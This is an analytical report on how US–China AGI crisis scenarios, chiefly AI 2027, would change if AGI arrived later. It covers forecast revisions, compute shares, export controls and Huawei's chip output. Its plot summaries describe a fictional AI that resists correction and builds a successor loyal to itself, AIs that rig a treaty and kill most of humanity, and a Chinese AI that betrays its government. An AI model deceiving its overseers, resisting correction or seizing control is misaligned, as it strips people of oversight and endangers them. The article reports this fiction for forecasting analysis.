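# How US–China AGI confrontation narratives change under longer timelines

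## The 2027–2029 crisis story and three ways it could come later

Several widely read scenarios describe a confrontation between the United States and China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The best known have short timelines and place the crisis between 2027 and 2029. In these stories, American companies lead Chinese companies by a few months, and both governments come to believe that whoever builds AGI first could dictate terms to the other. Much of what happens next depends on the date, because China's supply of chips, the effect of American trade restrictions and the time left for diplomacy would probably all be different in 2035.

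The model for the genre is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit forecasting group. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text to make it more engaging. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read it. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, not a firm date, and their median estimates were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. The authors pushed their forecasts back in 2025 and brought them forward again in 2026, so AGI arriving in the 2030s is a possibility worth considering but not the expected outcome.

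### The terms

Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given milestone. Takeoff is the period between the automation of AI research and superintelligence. How long it lasts, which may be months or years, is a separate question from when it starts. Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI, mainly from specialised chips. A lead is the time a rival needs to reach the front-runner's current capability.

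The story also uses a "progress multiplier" to measure how much AI speeds up its own development. Half of normal AI progress comes from adding compute and half from better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. The multiplier applies only to the algorithmic half. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI help. At a multiplier of 10, overall progress is only about five times faster than normal, because the supply of chips still grows at its usual rate.

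### What happens in AI 2027

The plot follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In mid-2026 China holds about 12% of the world's AI compute. It maintains that share by smuggling restricted chips, buying older ones and making its own, which are about three years behind the frontier. DeepCent's models trail OpenBrain's by about six months. To concentrate the country's resources, China's leader then begins to nationalise AI research, makes companies share their methods, and has a guarded datacenter complex built at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. A single group led by DeepCent soon uses almost half of China's AI compute, and more than 80% of new chips go to Tianwan.

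Chinese intelligence agencies meanwhile plan to steal an American model. They expect to succeed only once, so they must choose between taking the current model and waiting for a better one that will be better defended. In February 2027 they steal the weights of Agent-2, which has tripled the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic work. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run it. The President authorises cyberattacks on DeepCent in return, but these do little damage because China has already cut the Tianwan site off from outside networks. Both countries move military forces around Taiwan, home of TSMC, the company that makes most of America's AI chips.

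In AI 2027, OpenBrain builds an AI in March 2027 that outperforms the best human programmers, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By August, AI speeds up algorithmic progress 25-fold at OpenBrain and 10-fold at China's DeepCent, which is two months behind. Officials in Washington draw up plans to give OpenBrain other American companies' datacenters and, as a last resort, to launch military strikes on Chinese ones. In Beijing, hawks urge action against Taiwan. Chinese diplomats also sound out the Americans about an arms-control treaty, without success.

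Agent-4 follows in September. It is better at AI research than any human, and the multiplier reaches 50. OpenBrain's safety researchers find signs that it is misaligned, meaning that training gave it goals its developers did not intend, and that it is resisting correction. They want to shelve it, but DeepCent is only two months behind, so a pause could give China the lead. After someone leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, a joint committee of company and government representatives votes on whether to slow down. *AI 2027* has two endings, one following a 6–4 vote to continue and the other a 6–4 vote to slow down.

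In the race ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running, and Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals. DeepCent falls three months behind. China's leader, who fears both American power and misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. The President turns him down because America is winning. Both countries spend 2028 building robot factories and new weapons on the advice of their AI systems. In 2029 they agree to replace those systems with a jointly designed one, but misaligned AIs on both sides have shaped the deal to serve themselves. In mid-2030 the joint system kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

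In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a replacement whose written reasoning people can follow. The new model speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and the American lead disappears. The President then uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to move most of the compute of five trailing companies to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. China fears that it will never catch up. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it cannot get one. In December 2027, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate, but agree on none of them. Neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts the technical means of checking on the other.

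OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in April 2028, this time with an AI that follows its makers' intentions. In July, the American and Chinese AI systems negotiate a treaty. The Chinese system is misaligned and secretly betrays its government in exchange for a share of the resources of space. Around 2030, a bloodless coup in China leads to elections, and countries join a world government that is nominally run by the United Nations but plainly controlled by the United States.

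The size of the lead thus determines how long the Americans believe they can pause. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland recalled that the team had tried for some time to write a good ending with a slowdown longer than two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that allowed it and seemed realistic enough. Their difficulty is evidence about the conditions they imagined for 2027, but hardly proof that a longer pause could not happen.

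The same start could also lead to outcomes other than the two endings. The AI Futures Project has run more than 30 rounds of a war game that begins in April 2027 of the scenario, which its *About Us* page describes as the last point that feels anywhere near a robust prediction. Every round includes cyberattacks. China invades Taiwan in some rounds, and a few escalate to world war.

### Why the authors put America ahead

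Many readers thought the scenario underrated China, citing its engineers, power stations and companies such as DeepSeek. In a follow-up post, "Why America Wins", the AI Futures Project replied that the contest depends mainly on compute. It estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips, China about 15% and everyone else 10%, and it expected those shares to hold through 2027. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of large AI computing clusters, reported the same US and Chinese shares for the clusters in its dataset.

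In the story, China trails the US by only three to six months, despite a five-to-one US advantage in compute. Both countries' chips are spread across different places, and building a leading model depends on how much compute a single project can use. The authors expected China to organise itself better in this respect.

| Share of world AI compute | At the time of the post | Expected by 2027 |
|---|---|---|
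| United States, all owners | about 75% | about 75% |
| Leading American project | 10–15% | 15–20% |
| China, all owners | about 15% | about 15% |
| Leading Chinese project | about 1% (DeepSeek) | 10% |

Pooling therefore cuts the American advantage from 5:1 to between 1.5:1 and 2:1. The paper describes even this as generous to China, because the estimate assumes that Washington would go on enforcing its chip restrictions poorly, that China would pool nearly everything within about a year, and that American companies would barely pool at all. Relaxing any of these assumptions increases the American lead.

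They gave less weight to talent. Even if China came to have two to four times as many good researchers, its progress would speed up only a little. The AI Futures Project had modelled a much larger change, in which AI multiplies the research workforce a thousandfold and every new worker is as good as the best humans. In that model, progress became only 25 times faster, because researchers need compute to test their ideas and the stock of chips had not grown. Companies also hire away each other's staff and study each other's published work, so neither country can easily keep a large advantage in algorithms.

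Later data on chip ownership make China's position look worse. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of world AI compute at the end of 2025, a share that had been falling, while Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI left out smuggled chips and the foreign datacenters that Chinese companies rent, both of which Dean (2025) tried to include in *Compute Forecast*, the supplement behind the scenario's numbers. But these different definitions are unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Dean also estimated that China's four largest technology companies alone owned 9% at the end of 2024. If the lower figure is close, a Chinese project could not have had 10% of world compute at the end of 2025 unless smuggled and rented chips made up about half of it. The case for an American lead in a crisis this decade would then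 be stronger than the scenario made it.

The authors limited that case to an intelligence explosion before the 2030s, using the term for the rapid progress that begins once AI improves AI. If it does not happen until the 2030s, they wrote, "then we agree China will be in a strong position." They made the same allowance for electricity, which China can add more easily, though this matters little in 2027 because chips run short first.

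How much the AI Futures Project conceded depends on how strictly the United States enforces the restrictions. With lax enforcement, it expected a slight American lead in 2027 to shrink to almost nothing by 2030. With strict enforcement, it expected a strong lead that could last to 2035 and beyond, since China might then be unable to make its own chips in quantity until the late rather than the early 2030s. A reader can accept this forecast about supply chains without believing that China would win.

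### What in the story depends on its date

The plot depends on China's shortage of chips more than on any other assumption. Because of the shortage, the theft of Agent-2 fails to close the gap, and DeepCent still moves at half OpenBrain's pace. The shortage presupposes effective export controls, the limits that governments place on selling chips, chip-making machines or related technology abroad. Washington tightens its controls in August 2027 and again in December, and Chinese manufacturers have no time to respond before the contest is over. A restriction that delays a rival by five years is decisive if the crisis falls within those five years. Over a longer period the rival can build its own industry, and the restriction gives it a reason to.

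A fast takeoff makes a small lead matter. OpenBrain goes from superhuman programming in March 2027 to superintelligence in December. If AI speeds up algorithmic research by a steady factor of 50, two months of work yield what would otherwise have taken about eight years, at least until diminishing returns set in. A rival two months behind then faces far more capable systems. Without that speedup, a two-month lead is an ordinary commercial gap of the kind AI companies open and close all the time.

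*AI 2027* treats this speed as uncertain. It says progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than in its scenario, so that year's events could take five years. Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* argued for the slower end of this range because laboratories must test a promising change at many scales before they trust it, some tests last weeks, and chips for experiments are already the limiting resource. The reviewer expected superhuman programmers to make research somewhere between 20% and three times faster, compared with a fourfold gain in the scenario. The AI Futures Project had also allowed for this bottleneck, so the disagreement is about its size, which only laboratories that have automated much of their own research can measure.

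In the scenario, China is willing to consider war because its leaders expect their position to get worse every month and fear that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. They see Taiwan as a way to hurt the United States before that happens. The Inference Magazine reviewer doubted this part too, arguing that it is not clear AI would overturn nuclear deterrence, and that governments that thought it might would be alarmed, whereas the scenario's American officials are "jubilant". The reviewer did grant that belief in a decisive advantage could be enough to start an arms race, and the plot requires only that belief.

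In the second prominent short-timeline story, the United States is the side with limited time to act. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible versions of that year. In one, the United States has tightened its export controls, stopped Chinese laboratories from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and secured a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the other, it has done neither, and China has caught up. The paper put the American lead in May 2026 at several months or more and warned that the opportunity to lengthen it might not last. Anthropic has an interest in this argument because it competes with Chinese laboratories and campaigns for export controls. Its story has no war or AI takeover, and it rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. But like the first story, it depends on a shortage of chips in China, effective export controls, and a period of a few years in which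 policy can still decide the outcome.

Diplomacy in *AI 2027* also fails for lack of time. Chinese overtures fail in August 2027, again in November in the race ending, and in December in the slowdown ending. Technical means of verification exist by then, but nobody has used them long enough to trust them, and a government that expects superintelligence within months has little patience for inspections. Political will is also scarce, and an American president who believes he is winning might refuse a deal even if he had years to consider it.

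### Late arrival, slow takeoff and negotiated delay

People who speak of "longer timelines" may have any of three situations in mind, and the parts of the story respond to them differently.

Late arrival means AGI comes in the 2030s or later because it is harder to build than expected. Both countries keep building chip factories and power stations at full speed, since neither has agreed to wait. The takeoff may still last only months. If so, the crisis would look much like the one imagined for 2027, but with a stronger China.

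In a slow takeoff, the step from automated AI research to superintelligence takes years, whenever it begins. The takeoff could still begin in 2027, with China as short of chips as in the scenario. But afterwards, a lead of a few months would be less of an advantage, and governments would have time to see what is happening.

In a negotiated delay, AGI or superintelligence comes later because governments agree to hold it back. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computation used in a training run and track AI chips to check compliance. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a recommendation published in July 2026, has the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

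If superintelligence arrived in 2035 because the technology had proved difficult, the two countries would have competed for most of another decade. By the authors' own account, China would enter the decisive months with ample electricity and, unless the controls had held, ample chips. If instead AI research had been automated in 2027 and the takeoff had lasted eight years, American companies would have had the first automated researchers while also holding most of the world's compute. They might have extended or lost that advantage by 2035, but they would have started ahead.

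Under a treaty, the balance would depend on the terms. A cap based on existing chip holdings would preserve the American advantage for as long as the treaty lasted, while one that let the weaker party build up to parity would remove it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, sees this as the main obstacle to a treaty. The plan in *AI 2040* would give China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, which Washington is likely to refuse. But Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment.

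## How the authors' forecasts moved in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland, who worked on the forecasts behind *AI 2027*, moved their dates for AGI later through 2025. Lifland's reached 2035, well into the period when the AI Futures Project expects China to be strong. In 2026 both moved their dates earlier again, and by November they expected AI to take over AI research in 2027 after all.

### The record

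The table lists each man's median, the date by which he gave a milestone a 50% chance of having arrived. The AGI dates come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post. The later rows are for the Automated Coder, the project's name for the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. That milestone comes before AGI, so the two sets of dates are not comparable.

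| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | about 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

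These changes are small compared with Lifland's earlier ones. His median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in 2022 and 2035 in mid-2024. Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 from late 2022 until the beginning of 2025.

### What drove each revision

Lifland moved his forecast to 2033 in July 2025, after corrections to the forecasting model that the team had published with the scenario and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. Early results from a replacement model then led him to move it to 2035. The AI Futures Project released the new model, called the AI Futures Model, on December 31, 2025.

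The new model relied on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimates each system's "time horizon", which is the length of coding task it can complete with a given reliability, such as 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled human would need to do it. The forecasters choose a time horizon at which they would expect AI to fully automate coding. They then estimate how much effective compute (raw compute adjusted for better algorithms) an AI would need to reach that horizon, and project when a leading company will have that much.

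By April 2026, horizons were growing faster than the forecasters had assumed. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5, because METR had revised its method and newly tested models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had continued the fast trend. Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo so much that he also lowered the horizon he required for an Automated Coder from three years to one. With a constant doubling time of four months, that change alone removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months, from his forecast. Both forecasters' medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029 for Kokotajlo and mid-2033 for Lifland.

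A threshold that one good model can move by a factor of three is not very firm. The forecasters knew this, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admitted that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to full automation, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods. The one they prefer uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate:

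months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift today − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028. (His own median is earlier, partly because the full model lets AI speed up the growth itself.)

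The result is sensitive to today's uplift and the doubling time, and nobody knows either well. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought its sample was biased low because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. If today's uplift were 1.2, the same formula would give spring 2029. If the doubling time were 3.5 months, as the surveys suggest after a correction for one unusually strong model, it would give November 2027.

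The third method extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. A sceptic might not give that agreement much weight, since all three feed into one projection of how fast capabilities grow, and the same people chose the parameters. The AI Futures Project acknowledged the risk of unconscious bias. Its forecasters had tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, but Lifland had already seen the output of the simple uplift model.

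### How the press came to report a slip to 2034

In 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AGI from 2028, where it stood at publication, to December 2030. Newspapers usually reported a much larger move, from 2027 to 2034. In October 2026, *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) still presented this as a change in Kokotajlo's median, although he had by then been moving it earlier for months.

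The mistake came from confusing three kinds of number. The forecasters' mode, the single year they thought most likely, was 2027. Their forecasts have long tails of late dates, which put the mode earlier than the median. Someone with such a forecast can think an early year the most likely and still expect a later arrival. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by June 2027, a 50% chance by January 2030 and a 90% chance by October 2070.

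The 2034 figure appears to come from the project's website, which displayed the new model's output with every parameter at its median value. That output can differ a good deal from the median of many simulations, and it also differs from a forecaster's own view after adjusting for the model's faults. In January 2026, Lifland's forecast for the Automated Coder was a year and a half later than the model's output. His forecast for AGI was a year and a half earlier, because the model omitted the automation of chip research and of the wider economy. The website's default parameters were also Lifland's, so reporters were comparing Kokotajlo's most likely year with a calculation based on Lifland's assumptions.

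The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame for the confusion, because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. The scenario's dates added to the confusion. Lifland told AXRP that they were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, but that median had moved by the time the scenario came out.

China would have at least three more years to build up its chip industry under a median forecast of 2034 than under one of December 2030.

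### How the scenario compares with events

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario, while most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. They raised the figure to about 75% in July. The August update gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which metrics were used and how they were averaged.

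When progress runs at a fraction of the scenario's pace, dividing the time the scenario allows by that fraction gives the new timing. *AI 2027* appeared in April 2025, and its takeoff runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the takeoff would start after 32 months and end after roughly 50, lasting from late 2027 to mid-2029. Full automation of coding would come in mid-2027 at 75% of the pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

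This assumes a constant pace, which the forecasters doubted. They expected slower growth in training compute and research staff to reduce the pace, and AI's help with research to increase it. AI's measured contribution to research speed lagged far behind the other metrics in the average, partly because the team had since lowered its estimate of that contribution at the scenario's starting point. That contribution sets off a takeoff, so the average was a weak guide to when one would begin.

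The scenario's predictions about China were less accurate. Under the title "China Wakes Up", it had China centralising its AI research in mid-2026. The AI Futures Project judged in August that this had not happened. Its forecasters said they were not China experts but would probably have heard about it. They did suspect that Chinese leaders, like others, had begun to take AGI more seriously. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* offers a partial explanation, which is that constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities have led Chinese developers to compete in other kinds of progress.

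Two other predictions about China held up better, though the evidence for them is thinner. The forecasters still found it reasonable that the scenario gave China 12% of world AI compute, but admitted that they had no great sense of the true share. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own less than half that share. The forecasters did not grade the prediction for the leading Chinese company's compute because they lacked data.

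The scenario also put Chinese models about six months behind American ones. The August update puts the actual gap at about seven months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Another copy of the post gives four months, with a comment that this seemed too small because it implied that China already had a model matching Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. By late November, Ahmed (2026) was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on training Chinese models with the outputs of American ones might widen the gap to nine months.

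The lack of a merger between Chinese AI companies matters more than a change of a month or two in the gap between US and Chinese models, because the scenario's close race depends on China pooling its chips, which takes about a year. If Beijing has not started by the end of 2026, China's chips would still be split among rival companies in a 2027 crisis, and the United States would be further ahead than in the scenario. If the crisis came in the 2030s, China would have plenty of time to pool them.

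### The reversal of November 2026

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. The team examined performance data, training compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it.

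In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of such a large speedup by November below 4%.

All the authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as the point at which a company would rather have AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. Their individual methods gave a wider range of dates. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gave February 2027, while an extrapolation of employees' reported speedups gave mid-2028. They put the chance of AGI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

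The update kept one part of the geopolitical plot, theft by China. If companies train such an AI soon, the forecasters wrote, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model's weights. They called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is one study of one company, which limits how much it should move a forecast. Its estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR discloses that Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the main inference.

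Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, had at first largely endorsed METR's findings but came to doubt the conclusions others drew from them. METR ruled out training compute as the main cause of faster progress, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute. If Anthropic's experimental compute had grown at twice its usual rate, that alone could have made progress 1.24 times faster, according to one model.

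He also distrusts the reported speedups. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its staff a similar question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of headcount, or 30% of the team's compute, to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli infers a speedup of about 1.3 times from that answer. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's staff were choosing between newer and older models, not between AI and no AI, but it suggests that the largest self-reported figures are too high.

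Tadepalli's other objection is more relevant to a late arrival of AGI. METR measured the automation of AI research, but an AI that excels at AI research might still need years to become expert in everything else if the necessary data can only come from outside the lab. METR's findings don't settle this question. If Tadepalli is right, AI could take over AI research in 2027 or 2028, while China is still short of chips, but AGI might still not arrive until the 2030s, after a slow takeoff.

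Other observers moved in the same direction as Lifland's team, though not always as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within six to twelve months. Short timelines also appeared in the press, where Croxton (2026) wrote in the Defense One article *'I was seriously wrong'* that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027.

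Recent results give some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that most people had expected slower progress, including AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records in geopolitics. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic according to the August grading, which found that events had lagged behind its forecasts.

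### How likely a late arrival still is

The August forecasts give the most detail on the chance of late arrival, although they are for the Automated Coder rather than AGI. Halstead's model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident because the input data were rough, and he suspected that progress might stall if AI systems became technically skilled faster than they became trustworthy. He therefore lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 40% chance that it arrives after January 2030 and a 20% chance that it arrives after January 2035 or never. Lifland gave a 50% chance of arrival after January 2030, and Kokotajlo gave only a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030. AGI comes later than the Automated Coder, so each forecaster's chance of AGI in the 2030s or beyond must have been higher than these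 figures.

The November update lowered these chances but did not eliminate them. If the probability of AGI before 2028 is between 35% and 65%, the probability of a later date is also between 35% and 65%. Part of that probability falls in 2028 and 2029, so the chance of AGI in the 2030s or later is below 65% for the most cautious forecaster and below 35% for the most confident. Someone who shares Tadepalli's doubts could reasonably stay near Halstead's August figures.

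None of these forecasts accounts for a negotiated delay. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible, and the November dates likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Its earlier forecasts were unclear on this point. A government that wants to know when AGI will arrive would also have to estimate the chance that it or its rival decides to wait.

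## When China could make enough AI chips of its own

How much China would gain if AGI arrived late depends largely on how fast its chip industry grows. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Forecasters who expect China to make AI chips in large numbers in the 2030s disagree by most of a decade about when this will happen. They also mean different things by "enough", which could be enough chips for one large AI project or as many as the United States has.

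### From a design to a working chip

Huawei designs a family of AI chips called Ascend, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, increasingly manufactures them. SMIC prints the design many times over onto a silicon wafer, a thin disc that machines then cut into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the share that work is the yield. Packaging companies mount the good dies beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the processor. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting. A year's output of computing power is therefore:

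compute output = wafers × working chips per wafer × performance per chip

A company can finish only as many AI chips as it has high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for. If it has enough HBM for 300,000 chips, it can finish 300,000, however many dies it has in storage.

The number of transistors on a die depends on the machines that print the circuits. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), and ASML of the Netherlands is the only commercial maker of EUV machines. It has never sold one to a customer in China, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). SMIC relies on an older method, immersion deep ultraviolet lithography (DUV), which uses light of a longer wavelength and a layer of water to sharpen the focus. To print details finer than the light would normally allow, SMIC exposes the same layer several times, which takes longer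 and adds chances for error. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage until 2030.

Yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips because their dies are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that if 70% of phone dies measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same density of defects would leave only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies working. Huawei has responded by shrinking the two dies in each Ascend chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres. By the same arithmetic, that would raise the yield from 18% to 35%, though each die would lose some computing power.

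TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) concluded in March, from a teardown of a Huawei phone processor, that yields on SMIC's N+3 process would be too low for datacentre chips. Epoch AI believes Huawei's current datacentre chip, the Ascend 950, uses this process. If so, SMIC can make such chips, but it is unclear how many it can make at an acceptable cost.

### Memory as the limit

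SMIC has had more capacity for advanced chips than Huawei could use. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put that capacity at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, an estimate they called conservative. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year.

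Memory was scarcer. Chinese buyers had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, including 7 million that Samsung shipped in the month between the announcement and the deadline. The full stockpile was enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's 910C chips. Patel and colleagues expected it to run out by the end of 2025, and expected CXMT, China's main memory maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They concluded that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascend chips in 2026.

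Epoch AI now expects it to make 1.5 million, mostly by getting around the shortage.

| Ascend chip | Source of memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis was nearly right about Chinese HBM but did not foresee how much Huawei would do without it. The substitute memory limits the 950PR, which suits the first stage of answering a query, when the model reads the prompt and the work is mostly calculation. Writing the answer requires the chip to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, so Huawei reserves the 950DT, with its scarce HBM, for that stage.

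To compare companies, Epoch AI converts each chip into H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing speed of the Nvidia H100, which went on sale in 2022. Huawei's 1.5 million chips equal 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's 5.9 million equal 23 million, roughly 25 times as much. Even at the ends of the uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, its output is only 6% of Nvidia's. The measure ignores software, which probably makes Huawei's real position worse, and memory speed, which would make Huawei look better if compared alone.

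The foreign stockpile will not last beyond 2026, so Epoch AI also modelled what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. It used SemiAnalysis's estimate that CXMT's wafers for HBM will rise from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. It assumed that Huawei's share of this memory would fall from 75% to 65% as other Chinese designers compete for it, and that turning a wafer into a finished chip would take five months. On these assumptions, Nvidia's output would be nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and still about 100 times in 2028.

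Each of those ratios is the product of two gaps, which move in opposite directions. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but the gap in computing power per gigabyte grows to 9 times. More Chinese memory would therefore help less and less unless Huawei's processors improved too.

Smuggling would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia's output. If Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled HBM as its domestic supply in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

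China's prospects are better by 2030. In an optimistic case, China ends the decade with 18 times as much wafer capacity for HBM as it had at the end of 2026, and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in a year. That is a lot by today's standards, but Nvidia would still be producing about seven times as much even if its output had stopped growing in 2028.

### Performance per chip

Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Epoch AI expects them to stay that far behind until at least 2030. The Ascend 950DT performs about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's first chip to come near Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024, will be the Ascend 970, due in late 2028. Even if the delay stays the same, the ratio between the two companies' chip speeds can grow when Nvidia improves quickly. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is 6.75 times as fast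 as the Ascend 950 now, and the ratio will reach about 17.5 in 2027.

Without EUV lithography, Huawei has to improve performance in other ways. Until 2029 it plans to put larger dies, or more of them, into each package. It also connects thousands of chips into one system, which works well when the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips.

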